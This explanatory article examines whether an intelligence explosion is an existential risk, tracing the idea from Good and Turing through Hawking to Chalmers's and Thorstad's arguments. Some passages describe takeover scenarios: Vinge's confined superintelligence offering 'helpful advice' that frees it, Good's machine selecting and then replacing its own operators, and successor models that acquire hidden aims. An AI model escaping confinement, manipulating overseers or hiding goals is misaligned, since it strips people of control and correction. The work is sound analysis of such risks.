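# Is an intelligence explosion a genuine existential risk?

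## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would make it an existential risk?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating rate, until machines far exceed human ability. The mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, and for decades it interested mainly philosophers, futurists and a few computer scientists. It now concerns the companies that are handing their research over to AI. Some researchers think an intelligence explosion could end in human extinction, while others doubt that one could happen at all.

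### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. The usual term today is superintelligence, which means a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all such activities would also surpass them at designing machines. If people were good enough designers to build the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine should be able to build a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

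Good left the repetition implicit. Ord (2026) makes it explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each should be better than the last at AI research as well as at everything else. Without that chain, building one clever machine would not cause an explosion. The argument also doesn't specify how long each step takes or how large each improvement is, and much of the modern dispute is about those two quantities.

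Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He raised the worry about control in the same sentence as the forecast. Writers often leave out the condition, as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) do in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

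Later definitions add speed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) emphasizes the level reached, describing intelligence that rises rapidly and goes far beyond the human level. The full idea requires both rapid progress and a level far beyond human intelligence. If AI progress sped up tenfold for a few weeks and then stalled at the level of a competent engineer, it would be remarkable but would not leave human intelligence far behind.

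People often use "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, but *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the singularity as the supposed end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which some quantity becomes infinite, and Ord is not sure that anyone working on the subject expects that of real machines.

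### How AI would improve AI

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Ord's use of the term includes a program rewriting its own code, but the process doesn't have to take that form. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, it can involve a whole research operation made up of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the "self" as purely structural, meaning that AI research feeds back into AI research.

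In practice the loop would take place inside a company. To produce a new model, a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic needs ideas for better training methods, code that implements them, and experiments to find out which ones work. It then trains the model for a long time on a very large number of chips and tests it. All of this uses compute, the computing power used for training, testing and running AI systems. People used to do nearly all the thinking and coding, but they now delegate a growing share of it to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little help.

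Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a small example of the pattern. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. An intelligence explosion would require the same cycle to work across an entire research programme, and the finished model to take over as the next, better research agent.

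Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces still better systems. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. But once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, they estimate that a single leading company's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

People are still involved in developing AI. In September 2026, OpenAI said its staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a later stage, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. It says this stage has not arrived and is not inevitable. Ord uses the term much more broadly, to cover everything from cases where humans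 do almost all the work to cases where they do none.

The wide sense of recursive self-improvement fits a gradual handover better, but it describes something much weaker than an explosion. In Ord's usage, recursive self-improvement has already begun. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that even if AI systems become better at improving AI over a few generations, progress won't necessarily keep accelerating. Each improvement might be smaller than the last, or take longer to find.

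### Fast or slow, faster or better

A fast explosion would take weeks or months, and a slow one would take years. Which is possible depends largely on what the AI systems are improving. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops by their delays. When AI improves software (the algorithms, data and training methods), the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model, and improvements made after training take much less time. When AI designs better chips, factories need many months to adopt the designs and build up a stock of the new chips. When AI and robots make more chips, they first need new factories, which take years to build.

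A software intelligence explosion, in which all the progress comes from better algorithms and training while the stock of chips stays fixed, could therefore come most suddenly. Chan and colleagues concentrate on it for that reason. Davidson and colleagues set no minimum speed for an explosion, since any threshold would be fairly arbitrary. But the speed matters greatly to everyone outside the laboratory, because a parliament that could pass a law during a three-year acceleration would struggle to schedule even a hearing during a three-week one.

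Thinking faster is also different from thinking better. Hutter illustrates the first with a calculation by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AI systems do the research. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year. The next doublings take six months, then three months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, at which point the speed is, in theory, infinite. But the AI systems need not become any smarter to do this, because they could be having the same thoughts sooner. Hutter calls this a speed explosion and notes that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

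The two are hard to separate in practice. A machine that thinks faster than its surroundings change has more time to consider each decision, so it will often decide better. And a million tireless researchers of ordinary talent might well design a far more talented one. Ord argues that recent economic models of the subject, which mostly track how efficiently AI uses compute, describe a "labour explosion", a vast increase in the amount of AI work. He treats this as something of a lower bound on what could happen, because the AI workers could also spend their effort on becoming more intelligent.

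### When a risk is existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term existential risk, and in *Existential Risks* (2002) he applied it to an outcome that would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or do drastic and lasting damage to what it could become. The definition covers both extinction and futures in which people survive but can never achieve most of what they otherwise could have.

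An existential catastrophe differs from other very large disasters because it is permanent. Bostrom's examples of disasters that are not existential are a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade. He calls them "endurable" only in the sense that humanity could eventually recover. Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* gives permanent global totalitarianism as a standard case of an existential catastrophe. A regime that nobody could ever remove might qualify even if it took power without killing anyone. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be the deadliest event in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

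Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it not completely clear what counts as an existential catastrophe, and asks, among other things, whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value. Bostrom's wording raises a further difficulty with AI, because machines built on Earth would arguably be "Earth-originating intelligent life". On a literal reading, a world in which they had replaced humanity might not count as annihilation. But Bostrom goes on to say that such a risk imperils humankind as a whole, and most of the debate about AI follows that reading, treating an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

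A risk is "existential" because of what is at stake, regardless of how likely it is. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an existential risk, though few people would support drastic national measures to reduce it.

### Two claims

Whether an intelligence explosion is an existential risk depends on two claims that people often conflate. The first is that AI research done by AI would accelerate sharply and go far beyond human ability. The second is that this acceleration would put humanity's survival or future at serious risk. The overall risk is the probability of an explosion multiplied by the probability of an existential catastrophe if one occurs. For example, if the first probability is one in five and the second is one in ten, the overall risk is one in fifty.

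The case that an intelligence explosion would be dangerous depends largely on alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) divides the problem in two. Goal alignment concerns whether the system tries to accomplish the goal people set for it. Value alignment concerns whether it holds to sound principles when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when it meets situations unlike those in its training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers value alignment more important in the long run. Even a superintelligence that obeys its user could be dangerous, since it could help one ruler take power permanently. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists concentrated power and the lock-in of one set of values as risks alongside AI takeover.

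Either claim can be true without the other. For example, an intelligence explosion could happen without existential danger. Suppose a company's agents take over its research and make ten years of progress in six months. Existing alignment methods happen to keep working on each successive model, and when the agents reach a design whose behaviour they cannot verify, they stop and tell people. Outside inspectors watch the work, and no single company or government controls the results. Science advances quickly, though drug trials still take years and elections still fall on their usual dates. Anthropic allows for a similar outcome, in which models prove aligned enough to solve the remaining problems or wise enough to halt. It also describes the opposite, in which small misalignments compound as models build their successors, until people lose control.

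Now suppose that agents take over the research, but the speed-up fades because each new idea needs a larger experiment than the last and the company cannot get chips quickly enough. AI improves at roughly its present pace for thirty years. In that time researchers discover that models trained by other models pick up hidden aims, and each time people need years to find and remove them. In an explosion they would have had only weeks, and would have failed. The danger claim is therefore true in this scenario, even though no explosion happens.

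AI could be dangerous even without an intelligence explosion. Pachocki writes that an AI system need not exceed every human capability to be very dangerous, only enough of them. Chan and colleagues say that an explosion would "bring forward" risks such as biological attacks and loss of control, which implies that those risks also exist at an ordinary pace of progress. Refuting the explosion claim would remove one strong reason to think that time is short, but the other risks of AI would remain.

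### Why the question became practical in 2026

For most of the idea's history, no machine could do a useful share of AI research. By mid-2026, leading companies reported that AI wrote most of their code and ran many of their experiments. In September, Pachocki wrote that he strongly expected progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI was directing its research towards that goal because he saw no other way to remain at the frontier. In the same essay, he judged that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

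He also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues with 21 others, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found researchers divided over the risks, the timing and whether an explosion is possible at all. Chan and colleagues accept that the evidence is preliminary, but they argue that governments should prepare now because an explosion, once started, would outpace normal policymaking. Much of the evidence that would warn governments is available only inside the companies, which use their newest systems for their own research first.

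## What did Turing, Good, Toffler and Hawking say?

I. J. Good and Stephen Hawking both argued that machines could redesign themselves at an accelerating rate, and that humanity might not survive it. Alan Turing expected machines to overtake people and eventually take control, but he didn't describe machines building better machines. Alvin Toffler wrote for decades about the acceleration of technical and social change, and he worried about how people would cope with it. Their own texts therefore don't support listing the four together as people who warned of runaway machines, though writers on AI sometimes do.

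### Turing: overtaken, without an explosion

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked whether a computer could pass for a person in a typed conversation, a test he called the imitation game. He spent most of the paper answering objections to the idea of thinking machines, only one of which concerns what such machines would do to us. This "heads in the sand" objection says that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we should hope that machines cannot think. Turing thought it too insubstantial to refute and offered consolation instead, which he joked might be found in the transmigration of souls. His dismissal is logically sound, since an outcome can be dreadful and still happen, but he left open whether the consequences of thinking machines would be dreadful.

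"Computing Machinery and Intelligence" contains several ingredients of an intelligence explosion. Turing thought a machine could help write its own programmes and predict the effects of changing its own structure. It could also modify its programmes to achieve some purpose more effectively, based on the results of its behaviour. He expected all this in the near future. He also proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, because he estimated that programming an adult mind would take about sixty people fifty years. An experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution but hoped it would be faster, since an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that is likely to fix it.

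In Good's later argument the machine becomes the experimenter, whereas Turing's experimenter is always a person. Turing's self-modifying machine gets better at some task, but not necessarily at modifying itself.

Turing came closest to describing an intelligence explosion with an analogy to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were like the small pile, because an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few minds are "supercritical", and one idea may set off a whole theory. If each idea leads to 0.9 more on average, a single idea produces about ten in all and the process stops, while at 1.1 the expected number grows without limit. Turing asked whether a machine could be supercritical.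 But in his analogy ideas multiply inside one mind, and that mind doesn't have to become any cleverer. He didn't put much weight on the passage either, and described it as one of two "recitations tending to produce belief".

The mathematician John von Neumann came closer to the idea of an intelligence explosion in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser under his pen name (lukeprog, 2012), quotes him on a critical level of complexity below which automata can produce only simpler automata. Above that level the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself. Von Neumann was describing reproduction, and he didn't say that the automata would do research or that people should fear them.

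Turing said more about the consequences in two radio talks. The BBC's Third Programme broadcast *Can digital computers think?* on 15 May 1951. He gave *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951) on *The '51 Society*, a BBC programme made in Manchester on which a panel discussed each week's talk. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes the main passages of both.

In the Third Programme talk, Turing said that a machine that can think might think more intelligently than we do. Even if people kept control by cutting the power when necessary, he said, they would feel "greatly humbled" as a species. He compared this to the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us, which people don't worry about because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium. He called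 it "remote but not astronomically remote".

The Manchester talk went further, though Turing asked his listeners to assume "for the sake of argument" that intelligent machines were possible. Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872. Turing predicts here that machines would overtake people quickly, but he doesn't suggest that each improvement would speed up the next. The only way of improving that he mentions in the passage is conversation between machines.

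*Mocking AI Panic* (2015), by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, conflates the two broadcasts. It quotes Turing's remark about the next millennium from one, then reports him as saying that "then" we should expect the machines to take control. Turing spoke of the takeover in the other broadcast and gave no date for it.

Scholars disagree about how seriously to take Turing's predictions. Gonçalves reports that Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called the 1951 predictions "comic-strip stuff", and that Proudfoot finds "gentle mockery" in them, with a serious edge. Gonçalves reads them as satire aimed at intellectuals, who had the most to lose if machines could do their work. On this reading, Turing hoped that machines educated by ordinary individuals would spread power more widely. Gonçalves shows that Turing made the same argument every year from 1947 to 1951, so Turing probably meant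 it when he said that machines would overtake us. In 1949 he told *The Times* that current machines were "only a foretaste of what is to come".

Turing's irony matters more to the question of whether he was frightened. He spoke of danger, but the harm he described was mostly humiliation. He expected intellectuals to keep busy trying to understand what the machines were saying, and he didn't mention extinction in these passages. A permanent loss of control could count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, but Turing didn't present it as one. In his 1950 paper, he observed that the teacher of a learning machine will often know very little about "what is going on inside". This is a central worry for many safety researchers today, but Turing didn't treat it as a hazard. He used it to answer the objection that a machine can only do what we order it to do.

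### Good: both claims, and a change of mind

Good and Turing worked together on German codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on AI, that they also discussed intelligent machines there. In a 1951 book review, Good suggested that a machine would probably overtake us intellectually once it could do its own programming.

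In a 1959 IBM lecture that lukeprog quotes, Good said that people could set a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. It might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he said, would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings", which is close to what researchers now call alignment. Good made these points six years before the 1965 paper for which people remember him.

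In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how the explosion would start. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and spending a small percentage more would produce "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a much larger and more economical one. This would lead to an "explosive development in science", far faster than any before it. Medicine would advance enormously from one month to the next, and human scientists might be left with a minor role.

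Much of the argument depends on the step from baby to Newton being cheap. Good repeated the idea in 1965, calling it "fairly probable" that a machine of ordinary human intelligence could become ultraintelligent for double the cost. He gave no evidence for the ratio. If doubling the cost bought only a slightly cleverer machine, people might remain the better designers for a long time.

Good also hedged more in the 1962 chapter than in the famous 1965 passage. He admitted that his expectations might be wrong, including his guess of 1978 for the date. Machines might hit a ceiling and remain "merely fantastically useful" for tasks such as finding information. In that case, he looked to specially bred human geniuses for an explosion in the sciences. A note raises the possibility that a brain above a certain size might become impossible to organize, as large firms and countries can become. But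 Good thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. An associate editor of the book added that some scientific problems might resist even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time.

His plan for control was that sooner or later there should be only one such machine, under the United Nations, since rival machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed the two machines would meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide to connect themselves into a single machine. He called this "a possible route to world government".

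Good's 1965 paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine," a sentence that later writers quote much less often than the "last invention" passage. Good gave little argument for it. He wrote that such a machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and might solve problems "created by microbes and men". Barrat connects the sentence with the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. The connection is plausible for a paper drafted soon after the Cuban missile crisis, but the list comes from Barrat rather than Good.

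Good also considered that an ultraintelligent machine might do harm. To estimate its worth, he took an economist's valuation of John Maynard Keynes, no less than £100,000 million, and suggested a "megakeynes", a million times as much. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value might be negative, and that the human race might become redundant. He was less certain than his prose suggests. He wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once somebody built such a machine, but he rated the building of one in the twentieth century only "more probable than not" and described the paper's conclusions as primarily his opinions.

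Good kept working on the problem of control. In 1970, in a passage lukeprog quotes, he rejected the idea that people could simply turn off the power, which Turing had suggested in passing. The machine might recommend its own operators, ask for them to be well paid, and choose older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. Good concluded that people should watch the "motivation" of machines as carefully as they watch that of politicians. He called for an association to study the subject, because the repercussions would be enormous, "good or bad", even if an early machine was unlikely. By 1982 he was considering whether to build the machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems of making it ethical. That reverses the order of the docility condition, because people would have to trust a machine before they knew what they wanted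 it to value.

Good also had an unusual view of the worst case. He wrote in 1970 that if machines without consciousness replaced humanity, their society would be pointless and have a value of zero. He thought this better than many past human societies, where a few people lived in pomp and most in misery. Someone could accept his forecast of extinction but reject that comparison, because it leaves out the better future humanity might have had.

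In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society, an engineers' association, gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. Writing in the third person, he recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, explained that he had written it during the Cold War, and said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and compared people to lemmings. Barrat got the biography from Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, who remembered that Good had changed his mind. Nobody had read the biography aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat's account is the main evidence for it.

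Barrat calls this a U-turn, partly because he had thought of Good as an optimist, but the change was smaller than that suggests. Good had spoken of extermination in 1959 and of losing control in 1970, and he held to the explosion claim throughout. He changed his mind about the likely outcome and about the role of international rivalry. In 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to make peace on everyone's behalf, but by 1998 he saw rivalry as the reason nobody could stop.

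### Solomonoff and Vinge

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, worried about how suddenly machine intelligence would arrive. In a 1967 report on his work, he expected people to go from no practical experience of serious machine intelligence to having a very intelligent machine in about a month, and he saw danger in their inexperience. His 1985 paper *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* modelled the acceleration mathematically, with each doubling arriving sooner than the one before, as in Yudkowsky's calculation. Solomonoff called the date at which the trend would reach infinity the "infinity point", though any real trend must break down before then.

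The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did the most to popularise the term "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon afterwards. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He credited Good with the idea of the runaway process but thought Good had avoided its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge also doubted that anyone could confine such a machine. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of your own time, you would surely think of "helpful advice"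 that happened to set you free. Vinge allowed that the singularity might never happen, and he hoped that people might reach superhuman intelligence by using computers to enhance their own.

### Toffler: the acceleration of everything else

Toffler, an American journalist, became famous with *Future Shock* in 1970. The title is his term for the stress and disorientation people suffer when too much changes in too short a time. He warned that people faced a massive breakdown in their ability to adapt unless they learned to control the rate of change.

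Toffler's account of why change speeds up resembles Good's. Toffler wrote that technology feeds on itself. Someone has an idea, someone else puts it to practical use, and the product spreads through society and helps people have more ideas. He thought each stage was getting shorter. More than a century passed between the first English patent for a typewriter and typewriters that anyone could buy, and he expected no such delay for a modern invention. But people still have all the ideas in this process, and it can speed up over decades without any machine becoming a better inventor than its makers, so it is a theory of accelerating technology rather than of an intelligence explosion.

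AI appears in chapter 9, among speculations about undersea settlements, cloning and artificial organs. Toffler writes that humans apparently have no monopoly on intelligence, which puts him on Turing's side of the argument about whether machines can think. But the danger he identifies in the chapter as a whole is people's refusal to face the acceleration. He criticizes those who dismiss startling technical forecasts because they would rather not prepare for them. Elsewhere in the book he proposes institutional remedies, including an ombudsman to investigate complaints about harmful technology.

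In chapter 14 of *The Third Wave* (1980), Toffler describes an "intelligent environment" in which cheap computers spread through homes and workplaces and link up with each other. He asks whether the machines will take over, and answers that it would be naive to assume the odds are against us. He allows for a contest but expects people to have a fair chance in it. Hawking used the word "superseded" when describing the same contest.

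Toffler and his wife Heidi returned to technology in *War and Anti-War* (1993) and *Revolutionary Wealth* (2006). The first is about how armies change when economies do, and the second is about knowledge and unpaid work in the modern economy. Neither book's argument depends on machines that improve themselves and replace humanity. Grouping Toffler with Hawking therefore misstates Toffler's view, because he did not predict an intelligence explosion or warn of one.

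Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can still use Toffler's work. Schools, courts and parliaments would have to adapt to the explosion at their usual speed, and he thought they were already falling behind in 1970, when the fastest computers were less powerful than a modern phone.

### Hawking: Good's argument, with more publicity

In the spring of 2014, the cosmologist Hawking wrote a newspaper article with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The film *Transcendence*, in which a scientist uploads his mind to a computer, had prompted the article. They argued that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than they do in human brains, and that superhuman machines could then repeatedly improve their own design, as Good had realized. They thought an explosive transition was possible, though it might not look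 like the one in the film.

Hawking and his co-authors were more emphatic about the stakes than about the probability. They imagined AI outsmarting financial markets, inventing things faster than human researchers, manipulating leaders and developing weapons that people couldn't understand. They wrote that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, and the long-term effects on whether anyone can control it. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few small institutes was doing serious research on the problem.

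The article's best-known lines call success in creating AI "the biggest event in human history" and add that "it might also be the last". *Mocking AI Panic* quotes them in that form, from The Huffington Post, but the version in The Independent continues with a condition, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". Many readers have therefore seen Hawking's warning without its condition, just as they have seen Good's "last invention" without his condition that the machine be docile. These omissions make Good sound more hopeful and Hawking more fatalistic.

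On 2 December 2014, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", his most famous statement on the subject. He was answering a question about the new software that helped him write and speak, which used a simple form of machine learning. He said that primitive forms of AI had already proved very useful, but he feared machines that could match or surpass people. He said such an AI would take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete and "would be superseded".

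Those few sentences contain both claims. Hawking said that AI "could" end the human race, but that a self-improving AI "would" leave people behind. *Mocking AI Panic* points out that Turing had used the word "superseded" in his 1951 broadcast. Turing used it to describe a blow to human pride, whereas Hawking meant the end of the species.

Hawking didn't explain in the interview why a superior machine would harm anyone. One chess player or sprinter can surpass another without harming them. He gave his reason in October 2015, when he answered questions from Reddit users. He wrote that the real risk was competence, not malice. A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals weren't aligned with theirs. His example was a person in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill because it is in the way, despite having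 nothing against ants and perhaps even caring about the environment.

The ant analogy makes the danger claim easier to understand because it doesn't require a machine that hates people. It doesn't show that a company would build a machine with the wrong goals, or that nobody could correct the machine in time. Hawking told the same audience that researchers had no consensus on when human-level AI might arrive, and to distrust anyone who claimed to know for sure whether it would come in their lifetimes. He also said that if AI became so much better than people at designing AI that it could improve itself without their help, the resulting machines might exceed us in intelligence by more than we exceed snails.

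Newspapers gave less space to the benefits Hawking expected from AI. The 2014 article listed an end to war, disease and poverty among the things AI might help to achieve. At the opening of a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence in 2016, Hawking hoped that AI would help to undo some of the damage industrialization had done to nature. He said there that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that nobody yet knew which.

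Hawking's *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published in 2018 after his death, has a chapter on whether AI will outsmart us. It brings together much of this material, including the hopes for medicine and science and the fear that AI might develop a will in conflict with ours. Hawking writes that others expect people to stay in command of the technology for a long time, but that he is not so sure, even though he is well known as an optimist about the human race.

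Hawking never claimed to have discovered the argument. Little of it draws on physics, apart from the remark about arranging particles, and his account of how machines would overtake humans is the one Good gave in 1959. Hawking's fame brought the argument a far larger audience, but his fame is not independent evidence that a machine able to design a better machine would start an explosion.

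## Does the philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion hold up?

An intelligence explosion might not follow even if people build a machine that can design better machines than they can, although Good wrote that it "unquestionably" would. The machine could design a successor 10% better than itself, that successor could manage only a 5% improvement, and the gains could soon become too small to matter. To rule this out, someone has to show that greater intelligence keeps bringing enough extra ability to design intelligence. Philosophers have argued about this since 2010, but nobody has shown it by argument alone.

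### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out in steps, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. By "AI" he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He has three premises:

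1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++, his term for AI far beyond human intelligence. He attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every premise and to the conclusion. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a legal ban or plain lack of interest.

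"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these long periods to keep his claims cautious, but they make the conclusion weaker than an intelligence explosion in the usual sense. If AI++ arrived thirty years after AI+, every premise could be true without years of progress happening in months. To get more speed, Chalmers separately assumes that machines beyond the human level will run on much faster hardware than ours.

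Chalmers supports the first premise in two ways. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it faster. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so his argument doesn't depend on whether such a machine would be conscious. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Progress has been much faster than he expected, and people now dispute the other two premises instead.

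The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of building AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible because parents can't refine the process to produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since a more accurate emulation is only a closer copy of the same mind. Machine learning looks extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

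In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) doubts that this would be quick. He points out that learning algorithms often reach a ceiling on a particular task, after which no amount of tuning seems to help. But the second premise requires only one modest step past the best humans, and Walsh himself expected machines to become superhuman within 30 or 40 years. A critic who accepts human-level AI but denies this step must explain why progress would stop at almost exactly the level evolution happened to reach.

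### Does a smarter machine design better machines?

The third premise is a stricter form of Good's argument. Chalmers assumes that each machine can create a successor that improves on it by at least as much as the first AI+ improved on its creator. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough to make the machines a hundred times as intelligent as their original designers.

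The argument's mathematics is sound, but it relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, gains could shrink with each generation. If they were 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines would never get more than about 21% beyond their first designers. Someone who saw only the first improvement could not tell whether later gains would hold steady or shrink.

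Chalmers defends the thesis with the example of Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person but helped to create the computer. Small differences between designers therefore seem to produce large differences in what they design. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) is the most detailed critique of the argument, rejects this example for two reasons. It comes from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it can't show that returns would stay high over dozens of generations. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Thorstad is right on both counts, and Chalmers offers little other evidence.

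Chalmers has never claimed to have proved the thesis. In his reply to a symposium of 26 articles on his paper, he called it the key issue and said he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had come close, by objecting that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions already required each improvement to exceed a fixed minimum. This answers McDermott's logical objection, but defining improvements this way does not guarantee that any human or machine will be able to build a successor that meets the definition.

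A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences at Berkeley offered a parody that shows the same weakness. In it, a "superteacher" surpasses every existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Almost nobody expects one, because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better, and pupils' brains have limits. Machine designers can add memory or processors, which teachers can't do to pupils. That difference may well save Good's argument, but it would have to be added as a premise about machines.

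Walsh makes a related objection, which he considers one of the strongest. Being good at a task is different from being good at improving your ability to do it. In 2016 he observed that deep learning had made computers much better at recognizing speech but no better at improving deep learning, which still took people hard work. AI companies now use their models to improve the code that trains other models, so that observation is out of date. But the distinction still matters, because a model could become twice as good at physics and only slightly better at AI research.

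Chalmers can accept this, because he has a second version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires an ability, G, that amplifies itself. A system with more G must be able to create systems with proportionately more G, and people must be able to build a system with more G than they have. G might be programming ability, for example. A large enough rise in G must also always produce some rise in another ability, H, that people care about. If these conditions hold, G explodes and so does H.

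This version avoids the objection that "intelligence" is not a single thing, but it leaves open which other abilities would follow. Chalmers finds it more plausible that the ability to do science would follow than the ability to be happy. An explosion in programming ability might produce machines that write flawless software but are mediocre at diplomacy. Predicting that machines will outmatch people at everything therefore requires evidence beyond their rapid improvement at code.

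### Bostrom and Yudkowsky on the returns

Bostrom gave the argument a different form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Thorstad sets it out, the model has one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. Suppose the system does most of the work itself, so that doubling its intelligence doubles the effort. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two changes cancel out and intelligence rises by the same amount in each period.

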